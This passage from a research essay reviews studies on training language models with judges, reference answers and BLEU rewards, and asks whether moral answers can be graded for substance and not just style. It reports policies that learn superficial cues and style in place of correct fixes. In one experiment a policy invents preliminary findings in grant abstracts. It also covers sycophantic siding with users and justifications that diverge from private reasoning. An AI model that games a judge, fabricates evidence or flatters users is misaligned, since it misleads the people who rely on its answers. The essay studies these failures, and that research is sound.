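The figures are accuracies, except for Countdown-Code, where they are average rewards that include some credit for well-formed wrong solutions. On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the exact reward is within the margin of error, so it is safer to call those results a tie. RAL also trained for longer than the policies with the exact reward. In chemistry the lead is clear, and Bou and colleagues suggest a reason. When all the answers in a group are wrong, an exact checker scores them equally and the policy learns nothing, whereas the judge can still score some of them higher. On the other two tasks, the judge's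 scores did tend to be higher for answers that were numerically closer to correct. (Plain fine-tuning beat both methods in chemistry, so imitation by itself was enough there.)

Larger judges generally did better. On Countdown-Code, with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, small judges stalled or got worse, a 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the exact reward, and a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the exact reward within 4,000 steps. This fits the curriculum idea, because a judge can reward only the differences it can detect.

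A larger judge didn't always help, though. When Ye and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of a 3-billion-parameter one, the policy's score on the main chat test fell from 48.9 to 47.8. They conclude that the two models need to be evenly matched. RAL pauses a judge when it gets too accurate, which might explain why large judges caused fewer problems there, but nobody has tested this.

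These three tasks are very favourable to the curriculum. As Bou and colleagues point out, a product or a chemical formula leaves almost no room for style, so once the format is right, correctness is nearly the only difference the judge can find. Two of the judge's prompts also stated the standard for a correct answer. The multiplication prompt described the reference as the exact product, and the Countdown-Code prompt listed the conditions for a valid solution. Developers could also put principles in the prompt of a judge that grades answers to moral dilemmas, but no principle determines the right answer as completely as the definition of a product does for multiplication.

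### Where the judge stopped at style

Fixing faulty programs leaves more room for style, since the same fault can be fixed with a small change or a complete rewrite. Damani and colleagues trained a policy on fixes written by people, which tend to change as little as possible. When the reward came entirely from a judge trained alongside the policy, the policy learned to make small, human-looking changes, but its fixes were no more likely to work. When the policy received the judge's score only for fixes that passed the tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the changes stayed small.

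The examples clearly show that the changes are small, but a judge has to understand the program to tell whether a change works. Damani and colleagues reason that if the judge had learned to recognise correct fixes, its reward would have raised accuracy too. They found the same weakness in their own version of Countdown-Code, where training on the judge's score alone barely improved accuracy. Their results may differ from RAL's because their judge had only 3 billion parameters, the same as their policy, but the training data and the judge's input also differed.

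An experiment with short stories shows how a co-trained judge can keep relying on a superficial cue. A judge that read the full stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when the judge read short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

Moral dilemmas seem more like fixing programs than like multiplication. A judge can easily spot the caveat at the end of an approved answer, but it needs some moral understanding of the case to tell whether the answer found the consideration that matters. Ethics may be easier than fixing programs in that the relevant reasoning is in the text, so the judge doesn't have to work out what a program would do. I expect a strong judge would eventually notice that approved answers keep mentioning people like the nephew. It is much less clear whether it would also learn when such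 a person should be the deciding consideration.

Having too few examples could be another obstacle. Bou and colleagues used between 5,000 and about 20,000 reference answers per task. A developer who asks people to approve moral answers one at a time may have far fewer, and the judge could then just learn the habits of the few people who wrote them.

### Grant abstracts that could pass for real

The last RAL experiment came closest to the kind of writing where style imitation is a concern. The policy, Qwen3-32B, received only the title of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health and wrote the abstract. The judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the references were almost 20,000 real abstracts. Afterwards, evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract with the same title and had to pick out the generated one.

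| Source of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B before RAL | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% |

The experts all had a doctorate in a biomedical field or were working towards one. Their figure of 55% was within the 9-point margin of error of the 50% expected from random guessing, so they could not tell the policy's abstracts from real ones. Five language models that were not involved in the training did better. They misclassified the policy's abstracts as real about 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% for any other source.

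This test measures resemblance and is a poor guide to merit. Before RAL, Qwen3-32B already fooled the experts about twice as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but I doubt anyone would conclude that it had better research ideas. A brilliant abstract in an unusual style would do badly on the test.

The policy imitated more than phrasing. Bou and colleagues read samples from different stages of training and found that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and experiments designed to test them. The policy had no preliminary findings, but it learned to make them up because real applicants report early results. In an abstract about a treatment for kidney injury, it reported that its nanomedicine had worked better in mice than the leading drug candidate. All five language models and most of the experts took this abstract for the real one.

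In this case the policy learned to imitate the structure of an argument as well as its surface style, but not to make the argument true. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the policy and the judge real results to work from. A policy trained on approved answers to moral questions might similarly learn to weigh one person's claim against another's, yet write a well-structured paragraph that leaves out the person who matters most. Such an answer would be harder to catch than one that copied only the opening and the caveat.

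To test merit, an evaluator must judge which text is better rather than which is real. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each of their model's poems with an expert's on literary quality and on how well it followed the instructions. Their 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of the comparisons, up from 1.2% before training, while ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' poems reached only 5.9%. If GPT-5's judgments of poetry are reliable, this suggests that learning to resemble good examples can improve open-ended writing.

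### Word overlap as a reward

An even cruder reward has produced good results. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, trained policies to follow general instructions with BLEU, an old measure from machine translation that counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. BLEU does not measure meaning and never changes during training, so it should be easy to exploit.

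BLEU nevertheless agreed well with people's preferences. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five reference answers gave the higher score to the answer the human user preferred 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers, did so 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched the user's preference 65.1% of the time. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references, and fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

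BLEU also worked as a training reward. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 on four chat benchmarks before training, 44.6 after training with BLEU and 45.9 after training with a reward model. Fine-tuning it directly on the reference answers for the same number of steps did about as well, at 45.8. The policy trained with BLEU also made better-supported factual claims than the one trained with the reward model on two of three test sets, and tied on the third. These results suggest that copying good examples need not be superficial.

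Chang and colleagues worried that the benchmarks, which a language model scored, might hide reward hacking, so two people compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU policy and the reward-model policy. The first annotator rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model policy's answer in the remaining 47.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, though they had not seen any outputs beforehand. Their agreement was only fair on the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

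The comparison makes it unlikely that the BLEU policy's answers were gibberish stuffed with matching phrases, or much worse than the other policy's. It cannot show whether either policy improved in substance, because the annotators gave only one overall preference and both policies might have learned similar ways to please. The researchers also removed stock openers such as "Certainly!" before the comparison. This helped hide which policy had written each answer, but it also removed some of the style whose effect we would want to measure. The questions came from general chat benchmarks, so the result provides little evidence about moral judgement.

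BLEU probably works in general chat because good references contain the right facts, so an answer that states those facts shares words with the reference. In one example, the user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The better answer shared the number 6.1 and the headings for the two languages with the reference, and scored 0.18 against 0.10 for the other answer. BLEU agreed with people much less on maths and reasoning, where the same solution can be written in many ways.

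A moral verdict may take up only a few words, so BLEU would give it little weight. In Mara's dilemma, BLEU would clearly score the polished answer higher than the blunt one, even though the polished answer overlooks the child and only the blunt one gets the verdict right. The polished answer begins with the same ten words as the approved answer. The blunt answer never shares more than three words in a row with the approved answer, and the penalty for being short would cut its score by about three quarters.

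## Can the style of a moral answer be separated from its substance?

BLEU would score the polished answer to Mara's dilemma higher. If we call that a mistake, we assume we can tell the answer's style from its substance. This is harder than it sounds in moral writing, because words that look decorative sometimes express part of the judgement.

The approved answer ends with the caveat "I do not know what caused the blackouts, and a doctor may find something harmless." That finding could change the verdict, because it would remove most of the danger to the nephew and, with it, the main reason to break the promise. The polished answer ends with "I don't know his full history, and a doctor may disagree." This caveat leaves open what the doctor might disagree about and what Mara should do then, and it would fit almost any advice about a sick relative.

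*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a scoring guide for AI judges that makes a similar distinction. A hedge earns points if it limits how certain the speaker is, as "in some cases" can, while filler that sets no real limit scores close to zero. The guide treats such hedging as good in conversation because a speaker who admits there may be more to consider gives the other person less reason to argue.

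Tone can also be part of treating someone well. Mara is about to break a promise to her father, and an answer that recognises how hard this is treats her with more care than a bare "Tell your sister" does. The sympathy is still style, but a judge can reasonably give it some credit. The judge makes an error if it gives so much credit that the sympathy makes up for overlooking the child.

Careful readers can often distinguish real reconsideration from surface hedging in a way that counting hedges can't. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two people read 100 reasoning traces, the text that some models write before answering, and distinguish reconsideration that could have changed the verdict from surface hedging. The two readers agreed 89.5% of the time. Verdicts were less consistent when models visibly reconsidered. When models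 rechecked their conclusions under all three ways of asking, the verdicts agreed in only 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. Harder dilemmas probably cause both the checking and the disagreement.

An evaluator also cannot ignore the wording and check only the verdict, at least where reasonable people disagree. A well-reasoned answer may reach a different verdict from the exemplar's, and an answer may match the exemplar's verdict by luck. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar therefore argue that evaluating moral competence takes more than checking whether outputs are acceptable.

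### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

A 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral competence from moral performance. Joshua May, one of its co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) summarises performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

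This definition is fairly modest, since a model could meet it without motivation, responsibility or concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a stronger sense of moral competence that requires all three, and concludes that current models lack it.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished having a capacity from showing it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can be mistaken. She may have misunderstood the question. A single failure or success therefore does not establish whether she has the capacity, and the same is true of a single clumsy or beautiful answer from a model.

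Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle to testing competence the facsimile problem. Henselmans and colleagues explain that a language model's architecture doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. The model may be reproducing patterns from its training data. Famous dilemmas are especially unreliable tests because both the questions and commentary on them appear in that data. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, and offer one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Training with exemplars adds another source of facsimiles, since the policy can also reproduce whatever its judge has rewarded.

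Cue words can also mislead researchers who look inside the model. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied how 14 open-weight models complete short phrases about conduct. They first located internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded much more to the word "morally" than to what the phrase was about.

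Even so, when prompted to say what a phrase was "a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen, such as morality, etiquette or prudence, 81 to 92% of the time. A model can evidently react to a moral cue word and also represent, to some extent, what is morally at stake. But the models were only completing phrases, and composing advice requires much more.

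### Signs of substance that need no agreed verdict

An evaluator who cannot check whether a moral verdict is right can still change the facts of the case and see whether the verdict changes. In an example from UAB Reporter, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning a surprise party. A model that condemns the lie just as firmly after being told about the party has missed a morally relevant fact.

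Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested this kind of sensitivity in nine models acting as agents in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. In one scenario, the model works in technical support and can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one for lack of money. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest.

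This test doesn't require knowing the right cut-off price. The model may switch its recommendation at any price, or never, but it shouldn't switch back as the price rises further. GPT-5.4 did so to some extent, becoming more likely to recommend the upgrade at the fifth price than at the fourth. Across three scenarios, only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on a measure where 1 means no meaningful reversals.

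A sound answer should also stay put when an irrelevant fact changes. Deceiving your spouse is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Models did much worse at this. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario with different wording but the same numbers and morally relevant details. For eight of the nine models, the wording alone moved the rate of choosing an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest shift was 99 points. (These experiments reword the dilemma. Rewording the answer tests the judge instead.)

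Any such test needs a baseline, because models sometimes contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit and found that the models contradicted themselves about 8% of the time. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the baseline. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

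A model may be right to consider point of view, because someone who tells a story about their own quarrel has a stake in it, and a listener may reasonably discount some of what they say. The researchers also tailored the instructions to the format of each story, which may explain some of the flipped verdicts. Changing the instructions to ask for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, flipped 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered stories.

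Stability alone proves little, since a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. In another scenario from Libert and colleagues, a prospective customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, however sensitive the data. It kept insisting on disclosure even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. So an evaluator needs to vary both relevant and irrelevant facts in the same case. Deciding which facts are relevant is also a moral judgement, but people who disagree about a verdict can often agree that some facts, such as the day of the week, are irrelevant.

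An answer also shows substance by naming the considerations that matter. One dilemma in MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning, concerns a music journalist deciding whether to write an anniversary piece about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. Good answers might mention that the other members may be blameless, or that someone else may write the piece anyway. A policy could easily produce four paragraphs on art and accountability without mentioning either.

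A test case should include some irrelevant details, because picking out what matters is part of the task. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models matched or beat people under favourable conditions but struggled to pick out morally relevant features among irrelevant ones. Naming considerations is also easier to fake than responding to them, since a model could learn to list everyone affected by a decision without taking them into account in its answer.

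It therefore also matters whether the stated reasons support the action. In the Heinz dilemma, a classic of moral psychology, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife but that he can't afford. Suppose a model writes that a life always matters more than property, then advises him not to steal. People can defend either choice, but the model's reason supports stealing. An evaluator can notice this mismatch without having a view on whether Heinz should steal the drug.

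Henselmans and colleagues tested this further by cross-examining nine models on 200 dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument in each answer and raised the standard objections, and the model being tested then had to defend its answer. Judges found at least one outright failure in 18.2% of the scored defences, and two of the nine models accounted for about two thirds of the failures. The researchers conclude that the strongest version of the facsimile hypothesis, which holds that a model that only matches patterns fails under questioning, is wrong for these dilemmas. That seems right for crude imitation, but a fluent model may also have learned how people usually answer objections.

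Caveats also caused a problem in the scoring. The weakest defences used uncertain verbs about 50% more often per word than the others, because models tended to soften a challenged claim instead of abandoning it. The rubric covered whether a claim had become narrower but not whether the narrowing was justified, even though conceding a good point is often right in a real conversation.

More worryingly, the models' public justifications sometimes differed from their private reasoning, so the reasons a model states can fit its action well without being the ones that led to it. For each of the eight models with readable reasoning, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning before it on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications.

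### "Moral ventriloquism"

If language models have mostly learned how moral reasoning sounds, they should sound mature whatever their size or the problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas. A language model assigned each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which he grouped into three levels.

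| Level | A typical reason in the Heinz dilemma | Models' answers | Human adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional (stages 1–2): punishment and self-interest | "He could go to prison." | 1% | About 15% |
| Conventional (stages 3–4): social expectations and rules | "Stealing is against the law." | 13% | About 65% |
| Post-conventional (stages 5–6): abstract principles | "The right to life comes before property." | 86% | About 20% |

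Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged stage 5.17. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern moral ventriloquism. They argue that models acquire the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning, without the development that normally underlies it, through alignment training that rewards answers human raters or AI judges find acceptable. This is close to style imitation, although the study did not involve exemplars.

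They also found that each model's stage hardly varied from one dilemma to the next, and inferred that the models were not responding to the problems. That inference is too strong, because a stage describes only the kind of reason someone gives. A human rights lawyer might appeal to rights in all six dilemmas while paying close attention to the facts of each. Skipping the human stages of development also doesn't show that a model can't reason, since it could have learned mature reasoning directly from adults' writing.

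The models' reasons and actions were fairly closely associated overall (a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave lofty justifications for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Two large models trained for reasoning had the smallest gaps between justification and choice. These gaps may be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and the same action can fit several stages. Heinz might refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he believes in a fair system of law. A contradiction within an answer would be more convincing than a mismatch between two stage labels.

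Kasat and colleagues say they inferred the link to alignment training from correlations. Unlike De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues in their experiment on moral arguments, they did not compare the same models before and after training. They also acknowledge a possible circularity, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what alignment training rewards and the judges had been through that training themselves.

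As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that probably had less training on moral questions. It used a sparser moral vocabulary, and they say it also had lower stage scores. But its average of 5.33 was higher than those of six other models, including GPT-4o and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. The control therefore supports a link between alignment training and moral vocabulary more than a link between alignment training and stage.

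The study does show that nearly all of these models use mature moral language, so such language is poor evidence of competence, whether or not the theory of ventriloquism is right. A judge that rewards it will be poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

### What models can name when asked

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) respond to the wider pessimism about models' moral reasoning, and most directly to MoReBench. In MoReBench, philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, and even strong models' answers satisfied only about 60 to 75% of it. Zhu and Lazar object that the tasks were different, since the philosophers listed everything a good analysis might cover while the models wrote one open-ended answer. So they asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and had a language model check which of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

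| Model | Philosophers' points captured in its rubric | Score of its open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Longer lists might explain some of the overlap with the philosophers' criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, against 23 for the philosophers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote about 23 and still captured most of the philosophers' points. A model with 3 billion parameters came close to the leading ones, which is harder to explain. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have learned most of the relevant considerations. The checker may also have been too quick to count broad criteria that fit many dilemmas as matches, which would inflate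 every model's score.

They argue that the wording of the philosophers' rubrics also held scores down. In one case, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The philosopher's criterion required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was suitable and humane for a large dog. GPT-5.4's own criterion required the answer to consider the dog's welfare and the suitability of campus life. The same answer failed the philosopher's criterion but passed GPT-5.4's.

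Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that were too specific by MoReBench's own rules, with a second model reviewing the rewrites. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score across 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were too narrow, such as one that required an answer to warn about the precedent of ignoring a therapist's advice. Its replacement asks the answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation, in light of the user's worsening condition and reasons for hesitating. That is fairer to answers that take a different approach, but broad criteria are also easier to satisfy with stock phrases. The higher scores don't show how much of the increase came from fairer grading and how much from stock phrases.

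The models' rubrics also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers', on 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers. Almost three fifths of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom, framing or epistemic humility, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. Only 15% concerned consequences, compared with 36% of the philosophers' unique points. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of the models' additions may not count as substantive moral considerations. Many describe how a thoughtful answer sounds as much as what it should take into account, so a judge that used them as criteria could reward style.

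Zhu and Lazar's results are still good evidence that models can name most of the relevant considerations when asked to list them. This is compatible with moral ventriloquism, because a model can know these considerations and still write advice that makes little use of them. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

The gap between the two columns is largest for the small models, the size that researchers often train in experiments on reward hacking. Part of the gap is an artefact of comparing a list with an essay. But if a policy would name the nephew in a list and leave him out of its advice to Mara, it has already learned that children in cars matter, and its training needs to reward using that knowledge more than writing another sympathetic opening.

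## Does rewarding moral arguments improve moral judgement?

To try to get a policy to use its moral knowledge, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded it for arguing well, on the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better. The policy learned to sound more decisive, and its verdicts changed less often when the options were reordered, but its scores on tests of judgement quality stayed level or fell slightly.

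### Dilemmas with no compromise

The training dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 dilemmas and translated each into logical statements of the facts and two competing duties. For example, when a man steals bread for a starving child, the duties are to feed the child and to obey the law. A logic solver then checked that each duty could be fulfilled alone but that no action fulfilled both, and 156 dilemmas passed.

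This check removes dilemmas with an easy compromise, which the policy could otherwise have learned to propose every time. It doesn't determine which duty should take priority, because both duties are absolute in the logical statements.

The policy was a small Gemma-4 model, which the researchers call 4B. It argued each dilemma from five assigned frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. It trained on the resulting 780 prompts twice. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers and judged them in pairs. If its preference changed when the two answers swapped places, the pair counted as a tie.

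The judge's instructions listed 15 dimensions of argument quality in three groups. Logic covers whether the premises support the conclusion, rhetoric whether the argument persuades, and dialectic whether it helps resolve the issue and answers likely objections. The judge reasoned through all 15 and gave four verdicts, but only the verdict on overall quality counted towards the reward. The judge was also instructed to ignore writing style "beyond what each dimension itself requires". This is a large exception because the dimensions include clarity, tone, emotional appeal and order of presentation, so some credit for style was intentional.

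This reward doesn't directly depend on reaching the right verdict. If one answer defends stealing the bread and another condemns it, the better-argued one should win. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would also improve the model's moral judgement.

### Did the judge recognise good arguments?

The experiment would be a weak test of that bet if the judge couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, so the researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. The untrained 4B judge preferred the same argument in both orders for about two thirds of the pairs. Within those, it chose the argument that people had rated higher 78.5% of the time. This figure was 55.0%, little better than chance, where people saw almost no difference, and 93.3% where they strongly preferred one argument.

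Gemma-4 31B, which took no part in the training, was only slightly more accurate, at 80.4%. Its main advantage was consistency. It left 10.7% of pairs unresolved, compared with 33.5% for the small judge.

Because the judge and the policy were the same network, training changed the judge too. Its agreement with people hardly changed on pairs it could resolve both before and after training. But the share of unresolved pairs rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its preference depended more often on which argument came first. The network's greater consistency in choosing actions therefore did not extend to comparing arguments, which it did less consistently than before.

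The judge was reasonably good at recognising which human-written arguments people like, but nobody checked its preferences among the policy's own answers against human ratings. Those answers were long philosophical essays, and a judge that does well on ordinary arguments could still have odd preferences among them.

### More "must", fewer "because"

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked 101 features of the policy's writing, such as headings, sentence length and negation. They compared its answers from the first and second times it was given each prompt. In the second round, sentences were shorter and simpler, and bullet points and bold text replaced headings and numbered lists. The policy also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often.

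Two answers to a dilemma about state execution and human dignity show how the model's writing changed during training. Early on, it gave a reason for its claim, writing that a thing of dignity matters unconditionally "because it is a rational agent" that can give itself the moral law. Near the end, it instead told readers what they must do, writing, "To resolve it, we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus".

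Use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, but by only 0.26 after the researchers accounted for the answers getting longer. Words such as "can", "may" and "might" also became more common, so the researchers describe the new style as decisive rather than dogmatic.

The policy adopted much the same register whichever philosophy it had to defend. Its use of "must" and "should" rose by 24% to 49% under each of the five frameworks. "Because" became less common under all five, though by only 2% under social contract theory. Of the features examined, 86% moved in the same direction under every framework. The policy's use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000 even when it had to argue for Kantian ethics, so it wasn't shifting towards Kantianism either.

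To test whether the reward was driving these changes, the researchers checked whether answers with more of a feature had a higher advantage than others in the same group of eight. Half of the features that shifted in every training run had a statistically significant link to reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction. "Must" and "should" had the strongest link.

That is good evidence that the judge's preferences shaped the register, but it doesn't establish that the judge rewarded style independently of argument. Answers that used "must" more often might also have been better argued, and the judge could have been rewarding that. The judge's overall preference correlated most strongly with its dialectic verdict (0.94) and least with its rhetoric verdict (0.53). These verdicts can't settle the matter, though, because a judge might credit an answer with resolving the issue partly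 because it sounds resolved. Separating the effects of style and argument would require changing an answer's wording while keeping its argument the same.

The reward doesn't explain all the changes in style. The other half of the features had no clear link to it, and bullet points became more common even though the judge slightly disfavoured them.

### What happened to its judgement

The researchers then gave the model before and after training three sets of moral questions that it had not trained on.

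The first test came from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), whose survey gives a model a situation and two possible actions. In one of its 680 ambiguous scenarios, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The test presents the two actions in both orders and counts how often the model's verdict flips. Training cut the share of verdicts that flipped on the ambiguous scenarios from 14.3% to 6.6%.

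Order is morally irrelevant, so fewer flips are an improvement. But neither action in these scenarios is clearly preferable, so the flip rate can't show whether a verdict is sound. The model also chose its words partly at random during the test, so some of the original flips may have had nothing to do with order.

For everyday advice, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. The posts come from *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built to measure how far models protect a user's self-image. Three of its measures are most relevant here.

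Indirectness, the share of replies that hedge or give vague suggestions where they could give clear guidance, fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Each version of the model scored its own replies, which is a weak method, so the researchers had the 31B model rescore them. In those scores, indirectness fell from 11.2% to 0.6%. Under both methods, the decisive style carried over from philosophical essays to ordinary advice.

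The test for siding with the narrator presents each quarrel twice, once as the original poster told it and once from the other person's side. In an example from Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself by siding with whoever was asking. The 4B model did this in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.

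That is close to the average of 48% that Cheng and colleagues found for 11 models, but the rate depends heavily on the test. Klem and Peters measured 43% for DeepSeek in its consumer app and 82.3% through its developer interface. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points when only faithful rewrites counted. The 4B model answered the same posts before and after training, so these problems affect the measured change less than the rate itself.

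Framing acceptance is the share of replies that accept the user's description of the situation without questioning it. If Mara described her father's blackouts as "a bit of tiredness", a reply that advised her on that basis would count. The rate rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. It also rose when the 31B model scored the replies, but the figures were much higher, at 54.3% before and 58.6% after. The two scorers agreed on individual replies barely more often than they would by chance.

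The rise in framing acceptance is weak evidence of worse judgement, because users sometimes describe their situation fairly and accepting a fair description is not a mistake. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested the benchmark's framing scorer on replies that another model had written to reach the right conclusion in five different styles. The scorer flagged between 70% and 96% of them, depending on the style. But when good and flattering replies differed only in their conclusions, it flagged 10% of the good ones and 88% of the flattering ones.

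The last test used *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 709 fables, each with one correct moral and four tempting wrong ones. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. The correct moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked". The wrong options include morals from other fables with similar characters, and morals that another model wrote from the start of the story or from the characters' traits alone. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, or about 22 fewer correct answers.

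This drop is small but statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points. However, finding the moral of a fable is partly reading comprehension, and it differs from deciding what someone should do. Marcuzzo and colleagues found that even strong models often seem to match themes rather than reason morally, and that the best ones rejected about 20% of their own answers when the question took another form. The safest conclusion is that the training did not measurably improve judgement and may have slightly harmed it.

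De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the model became decisive without becoming more independent because a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and the easiest premises to use are those in the prompt. The training prompts probably encouraged this. Each one included the facts, the central question, the two competing values and the framework, along with an instruction to resolve the dilemma strictly within that framework, so questioning the premises would have meant departing from the task. The researchers have not tested this explanation, for example by checking whether framing acceptance rose along with decisiveness during training.

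### Changing the dilemmas or training the private reasoning

In the main run, the policy reasoned privately before each answer, and training adjusted only the visible answer. The researchers also ran two ablations, which are runs that each change one part of the design. One trained the private reasoning as well, and the other replaced the dilemmas from novels with dilemmas invented by a model.

Neither change fixed the problem. Both runs kept nearly all of the improvement in verdict flips, and both sided with narrators more often than the main run, by 3.7 points with trained reasoning and 4.6 points with invented dilemmas. Those differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each version only once and another run of the same version might have differed by as much.

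In the run with invented dilemmas, the model learned most of the same style, nearly as strongly. The frequent use of "must" evidently didn't come from Hugo and Austen, which fits the view that the style came from the judge.

Training the private reasoning weakened the register and recovered 2.1 points of fable accuracy, though the model still did worse than before training. It also accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than in the main run, and results from the 31B model confirmed the increase. In the main run, the private reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078, and the two came to share less wording. Private reasoning may therefore reveal less about the answer even when a developer leaves it out of training.

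### Four examples instead of training

The researchers also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. In one version they picked the examples at random, and in the other they chose examples that showed the behaviour they wanted, such as not simply siding with the narrator.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips, ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
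| Indirectness | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
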